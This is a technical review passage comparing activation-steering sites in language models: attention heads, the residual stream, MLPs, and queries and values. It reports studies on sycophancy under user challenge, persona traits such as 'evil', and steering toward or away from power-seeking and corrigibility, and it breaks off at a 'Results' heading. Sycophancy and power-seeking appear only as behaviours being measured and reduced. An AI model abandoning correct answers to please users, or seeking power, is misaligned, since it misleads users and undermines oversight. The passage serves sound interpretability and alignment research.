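Doubts about localization go back to research on editing facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts known to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used causal tracing to find where the model stores a fact. For the location of the Space Needle, they added noise to the embeddings of the landmark's name, which cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.92 to 0.001. They then restored the original MLP activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the probability came back. Separately, they used the editing method ROME to change one layer's MLP weights so that the model would give a false answer.

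Tracing results barely predicted where ROME could edit a fact successfully. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between how much restoring activations recovered a fact and how well ROME edited it was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. This may be partly because there was little for tracing to predict, since ROME's average score was above 96% of the maximum in every layer tested except the last.

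Hase and colleagues also tried editing goals closer to what tracing measures. When the goal was to restore the true answer on the noisy prompt, tracing results were related to the edit's success. But always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose the layer.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues consider their evidence for localization stronger, but they accept that localization may not be necessary for control. The two findings are compatible. ROME rewrites weights to install a new answer, while causal tracing restores an old one. In Generative Causal Mediation, the test closely resembles the edit. Patching replaces a head's original output with the contrasting one, and adding the mean difference at a strength of 1 makes the same change on average. A ranking is more likely to be useful when the test behind it resembles the planned edit.

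Patching can still miss a good place to steer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) notes that some activations may have the same value for every input. Copying such an activation from another run changes nothing, but adding a vector to it might steer the model well, even though this wouldn't explain how the model normally reaches its answers. A developer who cares more about control than explanation should therefore test all heads and random heads as well as the top-ranked ones, tuning the strength separately for each.

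## Comparing sites on the same behavior

Selecting heads is only worthwhile if steering them works better than steering a whole layer. Im and Li favored the residual stream, but they didn't test selected heads. Three later studies compared attention heads with other sites, one on sycophancy, one on persona traits and one on the variety of generated code tests. Heads worked better in all three, but each comparison changed more than the site.

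### Sycophancy under challenge

Genadi and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B. Each model answered TruthfulQA questions in its own words, then answered again after the user expressed doubt. GPT-4o graded both answers. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that became wrong after the user expressed doubt.

The team first trained linear probes to distinguish conversations in which the model gave in from those in which it didn't. In Gemma, the best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, at layer 15, and the best on an MLP output was 97.3% accurate, around layer 10. Probes on attention heads were accurate for only a small group of heads, mostly in the middle layers. Based on probe accuracy alone, a developer would choose to steer the residual stream.

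They then steered each site along the weight vector $w$ of its own probe:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is presumably the standard deviation of the activations along $w$, as in inference-time intervention. A negative $\alpha$ pushes away from sycophancy. In the stream and the MLPs, they steered single layers. For the heads, they searched over the strength and the number of top-ranked heads together. They also tried random directions, as well as a system prompt that told the model to stay truthful and not to agree blindly with incorrect statements. All figures are percentages:

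| Method | Gemma, first answer correct | Gemma, second answer correct | Gemma, sycophancy rate | Llama, first answer correct | Llama, second answer correct | Llama, sycophancy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52.4 | 42.6 | 40.7 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 51.7 |
| System prompt | 62.8 | 48.1 | 40.7 | 58.5 | 48.2 | 37.5 |
| Heads, random direction | 50.0 | 42.7 | 45.1 | 54.2 | 39.0 | 42.7 |
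| MLP, random direction | 54.2 | 45.1 | 42.6 | 51.8 | 42.0 | 44.7 |
| Heads, probe direction | 54.8 | 53.6 | 34.4 | 51.2 | 49.3 | 25.0 |
| MLP, probe direction | 50.0 | 39.6 | 43.9 | 53.8 | 39.8 | 44.4 |
| Stream, probe direction | 51.8 | 46.9 | 41.2 | 52.4 | 39.0 | 44.2 |

Steering the heads gave the lowest sycophancy rate and the most accurate second answers in both models. The MLP results show that a signal can be readable without being useful for control. In both models, steering the MLP output along a random direction gave more accurate second answers than steering it along the probe's direction, and in Gemma the probe's direction was worse than no steering.

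The percentages fit a test set of about 164 questions, a fifth of TruthfulQA. On that assumption, head steering in Gemma reduced abandoned answers from 35 of 86 to 31 of 90, a difference that could easily be chance. In Llama, they fell from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is much harder to explain by chance. But random directions also lowered Llama's rate, to 43–45%, so roughly a quarter to a third of the improvement may come simply from disturbing the model. The probe directions in Llama's stream and MLPs did no better than random ones.

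The system prompt nearly matched head steering on Llama's second answers, at 48.2% against 49.3%, a gap of about two questions. The prompt also made first answers more accurate. But head steering led to fewer abandoned answers, and in Gemma the prompt didn't change the sycophancy rate.

#### What happened to valid corrections

A less sycophantic model could simply be a more stubborn one. Genadi and colleagues don't report how often the steered models corrected a mistake, but their other figures determine it. Correct second answers are either correct first answers that the model kept or mistakes that it fixed. Without steering, Gemma kept

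$$52.4\% \times (1-0.407) \approx 31.1\%$$

which leaves about 11.5% for corrections. With head steering, it kept 35.9% and corrected 17.7%, so more than half of the gain in second answers came from extra corrections. Llama kept 38.4% instead of 25.0%, while its corrections slipped from 12.2% to 10.9%. Neither model became noticeably more stubborn.

Steering didn't necessarily change the model's tone, though. When asked again about the T. rex, Gemma still told the user "You are absolutely correct to question me!" and apologized, but then repeated the correct answer.

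#### How well the result holds up

Across strengths from −10 to 10, steering the heads also moved the sycophancy rate in a fairly consistent direction, while steering the residual stream or the MLPs made it rise and fall unevenly.

The team also applied the best head settings to subsets of two other question sets. On MMLU, the sycophancy rate fell from 52.0% to 44.4% in Gemma and from 63.9% to 58.8% in Llama, where the system prompt did slightly better (58.3%). On ARC, a set of school science questions, the rate fell from 52.4% to 51.5% in Gemma and from 53.4% to 46.7% in Llama.

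On a different split of TruthfulQA, with a different judge model, the same settings raised Gemma's second-answer accuracy from 36.0% to 45.7%, about as much as before. Llama's rose only 3.6 points, from 36.0% to 39.6%, compared with 12 points in the main test. Nonlinear probes, also tested in that experiment, found a strong signal in more heads, but steering along their weights lowered Gemma's accuracy to 32.9%.

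Heads chosen by probe accuracy can also fail completely. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the best head probe in a Llama model was 78.5% accurate on validation data, but steering the selected heads did not move the model toward the target answers.

#### One layer against many heads

The largest confound is the number of places edited. The best-ranked heads can lie in several layers, while the stream and MLP edits in the main comparison were apparently confined to one layer each. Genadi and colleagues also tested MLP edits in several layers of Llama, at a strength of −10 in each. Editing one layer raised second-answer accuracy from 37.2% to 41.5%, but editing two gave 38.4% and editing four gave 36.0%. Editing four layers also lowered first-answer accuracy from 51.8% to 41.5% and could make the text repetitive. Since the strength per layer stayed the same, the four-layer edit was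 also much larger in total. A fairer test would divide a fixed total strength among the layers.

In Llama, the winning edit was also equivalent to a stream edit, spread over the layers of the chosen heads. The experiment shows that those vectors worked better than one vector from a stream probe, which leaves open how well the stream would do with better vectors. (In Gemma 3, extra normalization breaks the exact equivalence.)

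Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering works by reducing these heads' attention to the user's doubt. But a head computes its attention weights before its output is edited, so the edit can't change those weights at that token. It can affect attention only in later layers or through later tokens. A simpler explanation is that the added vector offsets some of what the head has already copied from the user's objection.

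The choice of direction also matters within the heads. The team steered Gemma along a truthfulness direction, following inference-time intervention. Both answers became more accurate, but the sycophancy rate hardly changed. About a third of the top 32 heads for truthfulness were also among the top 32 for sycophancy, and the average cosine similarity between the two directions was −0.22.

### Three heads for persona and style

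Izawa and colleagues looked for the point in the model where a persona first takes shape. They used the persona-vector pipeline on six traits. Three relate to safety (evil, sycophancy and hallucination), and three are matters of personality (humorous, passionate and "loser", a chronically defeatist persona). Their search has two steps, and neither requires steering:

1. Compute the trait's mean difference at the input and output of every attention block and MLP, then compare its direction across layers. In the stream, the direction changed gradually through the early layers and turned sharply once a particular attention block added its output. After that it stayed nearly constant. The turn came at layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 of Llama 3.1 8B.
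2. Within that layer, score each head by how much it contributes to the mean difference of the whole attention output:

$$s_h = \left(W_O^h\,\Delta o^h\right)\cdot \Delta a$$

Since $\Delta a$ is the sum of the heads' contributions, the scores add up to $\lVert\Delta a\rVert^2$, and each score is a head's share of that total. For example, suppose three heads contribute $(3,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Then $\Delta a = (3,2)$, and the scores are 9, 5 and −1, which add up to 13. The third head's score is negative because its contribution points slightly against $\Delta a$.

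Izawa and colleagues found three heads in each model that stood out across the traits and named them Style Modulation Heads. They are heads 3, 5 and 28 in Qwen and heads 24, 30 and 32 in Llama. For hallucination in Qwen, the team steered heads 8, 9 and 11 of layer 19. Ranking heads by cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a head's contribution, picked out the same heads. The Llama scores are worth recomputing before reusing the head numbers, because the published list for one condition includes both head 0 and head 32, which is impossible in a layer with 32 heads.

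A high score only shows that a head accounts for much of the difference between two sets of activations, so the team also ran causal tests. They steered the attention output one layer at a time, and the traits became much stronger only when they steered the layers they had identified. Steering MLP outputs had very little effect. When they steered single heads, those with higher scores tended to have larger effects, although the most effective head varied by trait.

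They also prompted Qwen to adopt each persona and zeroed high-scoring heads, first in layer 20, then in layers 15 and 19 as well. Trait scores dropped sharply, coherence and MMLU scores held steady, and zeroing random heads caused no comparable drop. This is weaker evidence that three heads control a persona by themselves, because the test also zeroed heads in two other layers.

#### Five places to add the persona vector

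Izawa and colleagues compared steering at five sites:

- the stream after the MLP
- the stream after attention
- the attention output before it joins the stream
- the three Style Modulation Heads
- those three heads plus one or two with opposing contributions, which the team thought might help keep the text coherent

They tested every site in two ways. To amplify a trait, they gave the model a neutral system prompt and added the vector. To suppress it, they told the model to adopt the persona and subtracted the vector. With six traits, that makes twelve conditions per model. They compared the sites by the trade-off score, the average trait control achievable while coherence stays above 80.

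Steering the three heads scored highest in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. The other three Llama conditions were the ones that amplified a safety-related trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination). There, steering the stream after attention scored highest and steering the three heads came second. The gap was wide for hallucination, 56.3 to 38.5.

Izawa and colleagues also published a more cautious version of the score, which uses the lower edge of the measured points instead of the upper. For sycophancy, it gives these results, where higher is better:

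| Site | Qwen, amplify | Qwen, suppress | Llama, amplify | Llama, suppress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream after MLP | 9.6 | 73.2 | 19.1 | 42.2 |
| Stream after attention | 19.9 | 83.8 | 17.9 | 52.6 |
| Attention output | 24.5 | 80.6 | 13.0 | 58.2 |
| Three heads | 31.5 | 90.1 | 23.0 | 90.6 |
| Three heads plus opposing heads | 30.2 | 89.9 | 8.5 | 68.9 |

Under this version of the score, the stream after attention ranks only third at amplifying sycophancy in Llama. The exceptions on Llama become hallucination and "loser", so which traits are exceptions depends on the scoring rule. The three heads' advantage in suppression is more robust. Under the cautious score, they did best at suppressing every trait in both models, often by a large margin in Llama.

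Including the opposing heads usually worsened the results. In Llama, it reduced the score for suppressing evil from 99.8 to 9.4. Those heads were probably not preserving coherence.

The effects on other skills follow a similar pattern. When the team suppressed a trait or amplified a personality trait, steering the three heads generally did the least damage to MMLU, perplexity and IFEval scores. When they amplified a safety-related trait, steering the stream sometimes did less damage to MMLU and IFEval.

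Suppression is closer to what an assistant's developer wants, but this test is fairly artificial. The system prompt told the model to flatter and agree with the user, and the steering vector came from the same kind of prompt. Subtracting the vector may therefore mostly cancel the instruction. Izawa and colleagues also measured praise and agreement in general, not whether the model abandoned a correct answer.

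The choice of layer may also have favored attention. The team chose one layer based on the attention-output results and used it for all five sites. For Llama, this was layer 14. When they studied steering in the stream on its own, they used layer 16 because earlier work had found it effective, so the stream might have done better there. This is less of a concern for Qwen, because the chosen layer, 20, was also the one recommended for the stream for every trait except hallucination.

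#### Larger models

Izawa and colleagues repeated the search on Gemma 3 12B and on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP weights for each token. They found heads of the same kind in both models, spread across several layers. In Gemma, steering the attention output strongly amplified personas at six layers between 18 and 28. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it worked at layers 27, 32 and 39, and the best layer depended on the trait.

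The sharp turn that identified the layer in the smaller models was missing or less clear, and in the larger Qwen model a head's score didn't fully predict its effect. Gemma stayed coherent even at the strength that maximized the trait, so head steering has less damage to prevent there. The team did not compare the five sites on either model.

### Attention and MLP edits for diverse code tests

*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) introduces STARS, a method that steers a model toward varied outputs instead of a particular trait. A model asked to write twenty tests for a program often writes nearly the same test twenty times. STARS generates all twenty in parallel and steers their activations apart at every token.

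Let the columns of $H$ be the activations of the $N$ runs at one site, and let the columns of $V$ be the vectors to add. STARS looks for

$$\max_V\ \det\left((H+V)^\top(H+V)\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V^\top V = r^2 I$$

The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the edited activations span. The constraint requires the added vectors to have the same length $r$ and be perpendicular to one another. For example, if two runs both have the activation $(3,0,0)$, their activations span no area. Adding $(0,1,0)$ to one and $(0,0,1)$ to the other gives an area of $\sqrt{19}\approx 4.4$. Solving the full problem at each token would be too slow, so STARS takes a single approximate step. This came within about 2% of the full method's result in about 3% of the time.

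By default, STARS edits the outputs of all the heads in one layer, before the output projection. The main score on TestEval, a test-generation benchmark, is the share of a program's lines run by at least one of the twenty generated tests. With Qwen3-1.7B at a sampling temperature of 1.0, ordinary sampling covered 60.0% of lines, random steering vectors 71.7% and STARS 91.1%.

Zhu and colleagues compared intervention sites only on Gemma 1.1 2B, at two strengths. The table gives percentages:

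| Setting | Lines covered, temperature 1.0 | Lines covered, temperature 0.4 | Tests that run, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 5.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| Heads, weak | 10.0 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Heads, strong | 34.8 | 40.0 | 3.8 |
| MLP, weak | 33.5 | 32.5 | 6.0 |
| MLP, strong | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The MLP site covered more than three times as many lines as the heads at the weak setting, but its performance collapsed at the strong setting, where the heads did well. Zhu and colleagues concluded that attention tolerates stronger edits. But with each site at its better setting, the two nearly tie at a temperature of 1.0. The heads cover more lines at 0.4, and the MLP site produces more tests that run.

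The two strengths also don't mean the same thing at both sites. STARS sets $r^2 = C\lVert H\rVert^2$, where $\lVert H\rVert$ is the largest singular value of $H$ and $C$ is 0.1 or 0.5. If the twenty runs have almost identical activations of length $\ell$, then $\lVert H\rVert^2\approx 20\,\ell^2$, and the added vectors have length

$$r\approx\sqrt{20C}\;\ell$$

The edit is about 1.4 times as long as the activation at the weak setting and 3.2 times as long at the strong one, so its size depends on how long activations are at the chosen site. Zhu and colleagues describe the second site as the MLP output in one place and as the residual stream in another. Residual stream activations are usually longer than MLP outputs, so whether the strong setting is large or overwhelming could depend on which site they used. Testing several strengths between the two would show much more about the sites.

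### Why results for heads and for the stream can both hold

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, four of the five persona edits add their vector at the same point, the residual stream just after attention. These four edits reach the same later components, so the three heads must have done better than the stream after attention because of the vectors, not because of how broadly the stream influences the model.

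On the cautious scores, the attention output beat the stream after attention in 12 of the 24 conditions across the two models, so leaving out what earlier layers had written to the stream brought no consistent benefit. The gain appeared when Izawa and colleagues also left out most of the heads in the layer.

A plausible explanation is that selecting heads filters the vector. A persona prompt also changes things unrelated to the persona, such as sentence length and topics, and a mean difference includes all of these changes. Keeping only the three heads that contribute most may remove much of this unrelated material. It could also remove something useful if the behavior depends on other heads or earlier layers. This would fit the exceptions on Llama, since Izawa and colleagues suspect that harmful replies depend on more than style. *LocUS* filters further by choosing heads whose outputs align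 with the directions of words related to the concept, then keeping only a matching subspace within each head.

There is also some evidence that much of an ordinary stream vector is unnecessary. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B kept their effect when about 85% of their entries were set to zero, with a gradient-based rule choosing which ones to keep. It also found that refusal vectors in the stream act mainly through attention values, MLPs and the final output matrix, so steering the stream already works partly through attention heads.

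Training can also do the filtering, which may be why the trained residual stream edits of Sinii and colleagues and of Heyman and Vandeputte worked so well. Their results don't conflict with a finding that selected heads give better mean-difference vectors. Adila and colleagues' argument for editing the stream doesn't conflict with it either, because it concerns edits that depend on the activation.

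The studies also measured different things. Im and Li chose their site by the probability of a single answer letter, while Izawa and colleagues scored whole replies and required them to stay coherent. A long stream vector could score very well on the first measure and badly on the second.

The evidence for heads also comes from small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters in the direct comparisons. In the two larger models that Izawa and colleagues examined, the relevant heads were spread over several layers. A developer working with a larger model may need to intervene on more heads, which would be less simple than using three.

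A developer could test whether filtering explains the advantage by taking the mean difference from the stream after attention and projecting it onto the subspace that the chosen heads can write to. They would then add the projected vector to the stream at the same layer, over a full range of strengths, and compare the results with the head edit. If the two do equally well, restricting the vector to that subspace was enough to produce the advantage. If the head edit still does better, the contributions of those particular heads matter, not just the dimensions they can write to. For the assistant, the test should also include a system prompt and the unfiltered stream vector at its own best layer.

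## Steering queries, keys and values

A query edit changes which tokens a head reads from, so no fixed vector in the residual stream can reproduce it. If a head in the assistant that gives in to objections mostly copies information from the user's "Are you sure?", a developer could try editing the head's queries so that it attends more to the original question instead.

### What a query edit does to attention

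Suppose the developer adds $\alpha u$ to the query at position $t$. The head's score for each visible token $s$ then changes by $\alpha\,u\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h}$. The softmax divides every weight by the same total, which cancels when we compare two tokens $i$ and $j$:

$$\frac{\tilde A_{ti}}{\tilde A_{tj}} = \frac{A_{ti}}{A_{tj}}\,\exp\left(\frac{\alpha\,u\cdot(k_i-k_j)}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $\tilde A$ is the attention after the edit. Torop and colleagues prove this formula for any query vector.

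Suppose a head with $d_h = 4$ splits its attention evenly between "rex" in the original question and "sure" in the objection, and their keys are $(2.2,1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$. Adding $u = (1,0,0,0)$ to the query raises the score of "rex" relative to "sure" by the dot product of $u$ with the key difference, divided by $\sqrt{4}$, which is $2.2/2 = 1.1$. Since $e^{1.1}\approx 3$, the ratio of the attention weights goes from 1:1 to 3:1, so the weights change from 0.5 each to 0.75 and 0.25. If the two values are $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, the head output moves from $(1,1)$ to $(1.5,0.5)$.

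Doubling the strength makes the ratio 9:1 and the output $(1.8,0.2)$. The output can never go past $(2,0)$, because the head still computes a weighted average of the same values. A query edit can only select from information already in the context. It also has little effect when the head already puts almost all its weight on one token. With starting weights of 0.01 and 0.99, the edit at its original strength raises the smaller weight only to about 0.03.

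*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) shows this kind of shift in a navigation task. The researchers optimized features of a model's queries to steer it toward safe, short or long paths through a grid, and mapped the final token's attention over the cells. Steering toward short paths, for example, redistributed attention across the interior of the grid.

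### Why the same edit to every key cancels

If the developer adds a vector $w$ to every key instead, each score changes by $q_t\cdot w/\sqrt{d_h}$. This amount is the same for every token $s$, so it cancels in the softmax and the attention weights don't change.

This was known from work on bias terms, the constant vectors that some models learn to add to their queries, keys and values. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023) derives that a key bias has no effect, a value bias passes straight to the output, and a query bias affects the attention weights. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calls the result for keys well known and concludes that models never need key biases.

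Keys are therefore an extreme case of a readable signal that gives no control. Torop and colleagues found that keys separated texts with and without a behavior well in a larger share of cases than head outputs did. Yet adding the mean difference to all of them changes nothing. (Editing only some of the keys does change attention, which is why it can make sense to edit cached tokens.)

#### The effect of rotary position encoding

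The cancellation needs a second look in models that rotate queries and keys to encode word order. If $R_t$ is the rotation for position $t$, the score before scaling is

$$(R_t q_t)\cdot(R_s k_s) = q_t\cdot R_{s-t}\,k_s$$

so only the distance between the two tokens matters. A vector $w$ added to every key after the rotation contributes $(R_t q_t)\cdot w$, which is the same for every $s$ and cancels as before. If the developer adds $w$ before the rotation, it contributes

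$$q_t\cdot R_{s-t}\,w$$

which varies with distance and in general doesn't cancel.

Suppose the rotation is 60 degrees per token in two dimensions, and both $q_t$ and $w$ are $(1,0)$. The extra scores for the current token and the three before it, from nearest to farthest, are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. Among these four tokens, the edit makes the head favor nearer ones regardless of content. In a real model, different pairs of entries rotate at different speeds, and the slowest barely rotate over a short conversation. The part of $w$ in those entries adds nearly the same amount to every token's score, so it nearly cancels in the softmax.

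Torop and colleagues leave the rotation out of their proofs and say that the arguments extend to it with minor modifications. Their published algorithm adds the steering vectors directly after the projections, which is before the rotation in the usual Llama code. The query formula still holds in this case if $k_i$ and $k_j$ stand for the keys as rotated relative to position $t$, but the exact result for keys does not. A developer can see how much this matters in a particular model by adding a vector to every key before the rotation and measuring how much the next-token probabilities change.

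### DISCO

Torop and colleagues used this algebra to build a steering method called DISCO, short for disentangled communication steering. It adds mean-difference vectors to the queries, the values or both at every token, with separate strengths for queries and values.

The natural comparison is with steering the attention input $z_t$. Queries, keys and values are all linear functions of it, so their mean differences follow from its mean difference:

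$$\Delta q = W_Q\,\Delta z,\qquad \Delta k = W_K\,\Delta z,\qquad \Delta v = W_V\,\Delta z$$

Adding $\alpha\,\Delta z$ to the attention input therefore adds $\alpha\,\Delta q$, $\alpha\,\Delta k$ and $\alpha\,\Delta v$ in every head. If the key shift cancels, this is the same as steering the queries and values in every head at the same strength $\alpha$. With rotary encoding this is only approximately true, because the key shift still has an effect that depends on the distance between tokens. DISCO lets the developer choose the query and value strengths separately and leave some heads out.

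Torop and colleagues first measured how well each site separates examples with a behavior from examples without it, using the midpoint rule from the mean-difference example. They tested four datasets on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. In all eight combinations of model and dataset, the share that reached high accuracy was larger for queries and values than for head outputs. One likely reason is that they recorded activations at the last token, where the answer is. The query and value there come from that token's own stream, while the head output also mixes in values from the question, which is the same with and without the behavior.

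#### The full comparison

For three of the behaviors, GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 4, and the team tried both to raise and to lower the score. For power-seeking, 1 means the model clearly rejects more power, and 4 means it would pursue power without considering ethical risks. Corrigibility here means willingness to accept a change of goals. The test questions propose making the model less helpful, honest or harmless, so a high score isn't necessarily good. The team searched for the largest steering strength that degraded no more than 3% of validation answers, then chose the best of ten strengths up to that limit.

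Truthfulness has a multiple-choice score and an open-ended score, the share of answers that are both true and informative. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with the best score in each column in bold:

| Site | Corrigibility, raise | Corrigibility, lower | Power, raise | Power, lower | Wealth, raise | Wealth, lower | Truthful, multiple choice (%) | Truthful, open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
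| No steering | 1.94 | 1.94 | 1.83 | 1.83 | 1.71 | 1.71 | 72.0 | 46.1 |
| Stream leaving the layer | 2.78 | 1.54 | 2.49 | 1.33 | 2.11 | 1.40 | 81.5 | 77.0 |
| Stream after attention | 2.96 | 1.60 | 2.25 | 1.32 | 1.98 | 1.47 | 76.9 | 74.9 |
| MLP input | 1.94 | 2.03 | 1.80 | 1.97 | 1.69 | 1.71 | 72.0 | 58.8 |
| MLP output | 2.52 | 1.50 | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Attention output | 2.60 | 1.79 | 2.62 | 1.36 | 1.93 | 1.33 | 78.6 | 67.1 |
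| Head outputs | 2.59 | 1.72 | 2.62 | 1.29 | 2.14 | 1.32 | 78.6 | 67.1 |
| Attention input | 2.99 | 1.37 | 2.91 | 1.32 | 2.25 | 1.38 | 82.7 | 82.3 |
| Queries | 3.29 | 1.66 | 2.54 | **1.22** | 2.05 | 1.58 | **84.4** | 65.8 |
| Values | 2.93 | **1.28** | 2.98 | 1.31 | 2.43 | 1.24 | 79.0 | **83.1** |
| Queries and values | **3.49** | 1.33 | **3.11** | 1.25 | **2.47** | **1.17** | **84.4** | 80.7 |

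And for Gemma 2 9B:

| Site | Corrigibility, raise | Corrigibility, lower | Power, raise | Power, lower | Wealth, raise | Wealth, lower | Truthful, multiple choice (%) | Truthful, open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.56 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.56 | 1.56 | 83.5 | 67.5 |
| Stream leaving the layer | 2.45 | 1.23 | 2.57 | 1.14 | 2.09 | 1.27 | 84.0 | 79.4 |
| Stream after attention | 2.33 | 1.19 | 2.20 | 1.18 | 1.96 | 1.08 | 84.3 | 78.6 |
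| MLP input | 1.66 | 1.62 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.50 | 83.5 | 67.1 |
| MLP output | 2.34 | 1.15 | 2.08 | **1.11** | 1.71 | 1.52 | 80.7 | 79.4 |
| Attention output | 2.54 | 1.26 | 2.30 | 1.12 | 1.88 | **1.02** | 84.0 | 68.3 |
| Head outputs | 1.87 | 1.66 | 2.27 | 1.29 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 84.0 | 67.5 |
| Attention input | 3.03 | 1.20 | 2.61 | 1.30 | 1.94 | 1.09 | 86.0 | **90.5** |
| Queries | 2.66 | 1.34 | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.35 | 86.8 | 75.7 |
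| Values | 3.17 | 1.18 | 2.57 | 1.34 | **2.25** | 1.17 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Queries and values | **3.61** | **1.13** | **2.70** | 1.24 | 2.13 | 1.08 | **87.7** | 86.4 |

(The paper gives the MLP output's open-ended score on Llama as both 71.6% and 71.8%. Only 71.6% is possible with its 243 test questions.)

A version of DISCO came first in 13 of the 16 columns, though this count slightly favors DISCO because it had three entries and every other site had one. In a fairer, direct comparison with the attention input, the combined version still won 14 of 16, losing only on open-ended truthfulness in both models. Some DISCO wins were tiny, such as value steering's two-question lead over the attention input on open-ended truthfulness in Llama. The gains in raising corrigibility were much larger, at about half a point on a four-point scale in each model.

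The value results are weaker evidence about the choice of site than they seem. Steering every value is equivalent to steering the head output, so value steering must have outperformed head-output steering because it used different vectors and different sets of heads. For wealth-seeking in Llama, for example, tuning selected only 6 to 9 of the 256 shared values.

There is some reason to steer only some heads. *What Drives Representation Steering?* passes refusal vectors through the value and output matrices of individual heads, and suggests that a vector that represents refusal well in some heads may represent the opposite in others.

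#### What separate strengths add

Queries could be steered three to eight times as strongly as values before the answers degraded. A plausible reason, based on the algebra, is that a stronger query edit can at most concentrate a head's attention on a few existing values, while the effect of a value edit grows without limit as its strength increases. Steering the attention input degraded the answers at about the same strength as steering the values. It applies one strength to both queries and values, so the values reach their limit while the queries could still be steered much more strongly.

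The strengths that Torop and colleagues chose by tuning to raise corrigibility fit this explanation. In Llama, they chose 0.214 for the attention input, but 1.49 for queries and 0.171 for values when these had separate strengths. In Gemma, they chose 0.438 for the attention input, but 2.71 for queries and 0.788 for values. Separate strengths helped even when they steered every head, and steering only the best heads helped further.

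#### When the answer is already in the context

Query steering did better than value steering on multiple-choice truthfulness in both models, but worse on open-ended truthfulness. Torop and colleagues suggest this is because a multiple-choice prompt contains the correct answer, so a query edit can direct attention to it. An open-ended question may contain nothing suitable to attend to. The open-ended scores also reward informative answers. In Llama, value steering raised the shares of both true and informative answers, while query steering raised the informative share from 65.0% to 92.6% but lowered the true share from 80.7% to 71.6%.

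The sycophancy case looks more like multiple choice, because the conversation already contains both the assistant's correct answer and the user's objection. That makes query steering worth trying, although none of these experiments measured sycophancy when a user objects. A query vector that simply turned attention away from the user's second message would also make the assistant miss valid corrections.

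### Attention moves off the tokens the model needs

Torop and colleagues limited how many answers could become incoherent but didn't test whether steering damaged other skills. *Don't Lose Focus*, by Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, found that query steering badly damages other skills, and traced much of the damage to attention.

On ordinary tasks with contexts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. The team uses "focus tokens" for the smallest set that reaches 80% and "tail" for the rest. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward power-seeking on ordinary prompts and compared each head's attention at each generation step with and without steering. In 31% of cases, the focus tokens lost at least 10 percentage points of the head's attention, and in 10% of cases they lost at least 25.

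In one grade-school math problem, a pizza delivery costs \$15, and the task is to find the total with a tip of one fifth. The unsteered model answers \$18. With query steering, the model replies that the problem doesn't give the cost of the pizza. Steering at a fixed strength lowered accuracy on 100 such problems from 75% to 53%, and 11% of steered replies wrongly claimed that necessary information was missing, compared with none of the unsteered replies. Because accuracy fell by 22 points, overlooked numbers explain at most about half of the new errors.

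#### Why removing all the rerouting removes the control

A query edit can affect a head only by changing its attention weights. By the ratio formula, a query vector $u$ leaves these weights unchanged only if $u\cdot k_s$ is the same for every visible token. Choosing $u$ to meet this condition on ordinary text would therefore preserve attention there, but the edit would have no effect on any text where the condition holds.

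The team looked for a vector that would change attention on prompts related to the behavior but not on ordinary tasks. They removed from $u$ the directions in which keys vary most on ordinary text. Removing directions that accounted for just 20% of the variation eliminated most of the effect on truthfulness, so the directions that matter for steering overlap heavily with the ones the model uses for ordinary text.

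#### Key-orthogonal projection, step by step

The team's method, SKOP (steering via key-orthogonal projections), blocks only the shifts from focus tokens to tail tokens:

1. Run the unsteered model on ordinary text. The team used 4,000 examples of math, instructions, everyday reasoning and reading comprehension. For every head, record the keys and split the tokens into focus and tail.
2. Pair focus tokens $a$ with tail tokens $b$ and summarize the differences between their keys in one matrix per head:

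$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[(k_a-k_b)(k_a-k_b)^\top\right]$$

3. Find the main directions of this matrix, its eigenvectors, and keep just enough of the largest to cover 90% of its total. If $U$ has these directions as columns, remove them from the steering vector:

$$\tilde u = u - UU^\top u$$

4. Score each head by $u^\top\Sigma u/\lVert u\rVert^2$, which measures how strongly a vector of length 1 in that direction would change the score gap between focus and tail tokens. Use $\tilde u$ in the 20% of heads with the highest scores and the original $u$ in the others.
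5. Steer the queries as usual while the model generates.

In two dimensions, let two focus tokens have keys $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, and let a tail token have the key $(0,0)$. The matrix is then

$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}9&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

so the first direction covers exactly 90% of the total. Take $u = (-1,1)$. Leaving out the scaling, it changes the focus scores by −2 and −4 and the tail score by 0, which moves attention to the tail. After the projection, $\tilde u = (0,1)$, and the changes are +1, −1 and 0. Attention now moves mainly between the two focus tokens. If we removed the second direction as well, $\tilde u$ would be zero and there would be no steering left.

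#### Results

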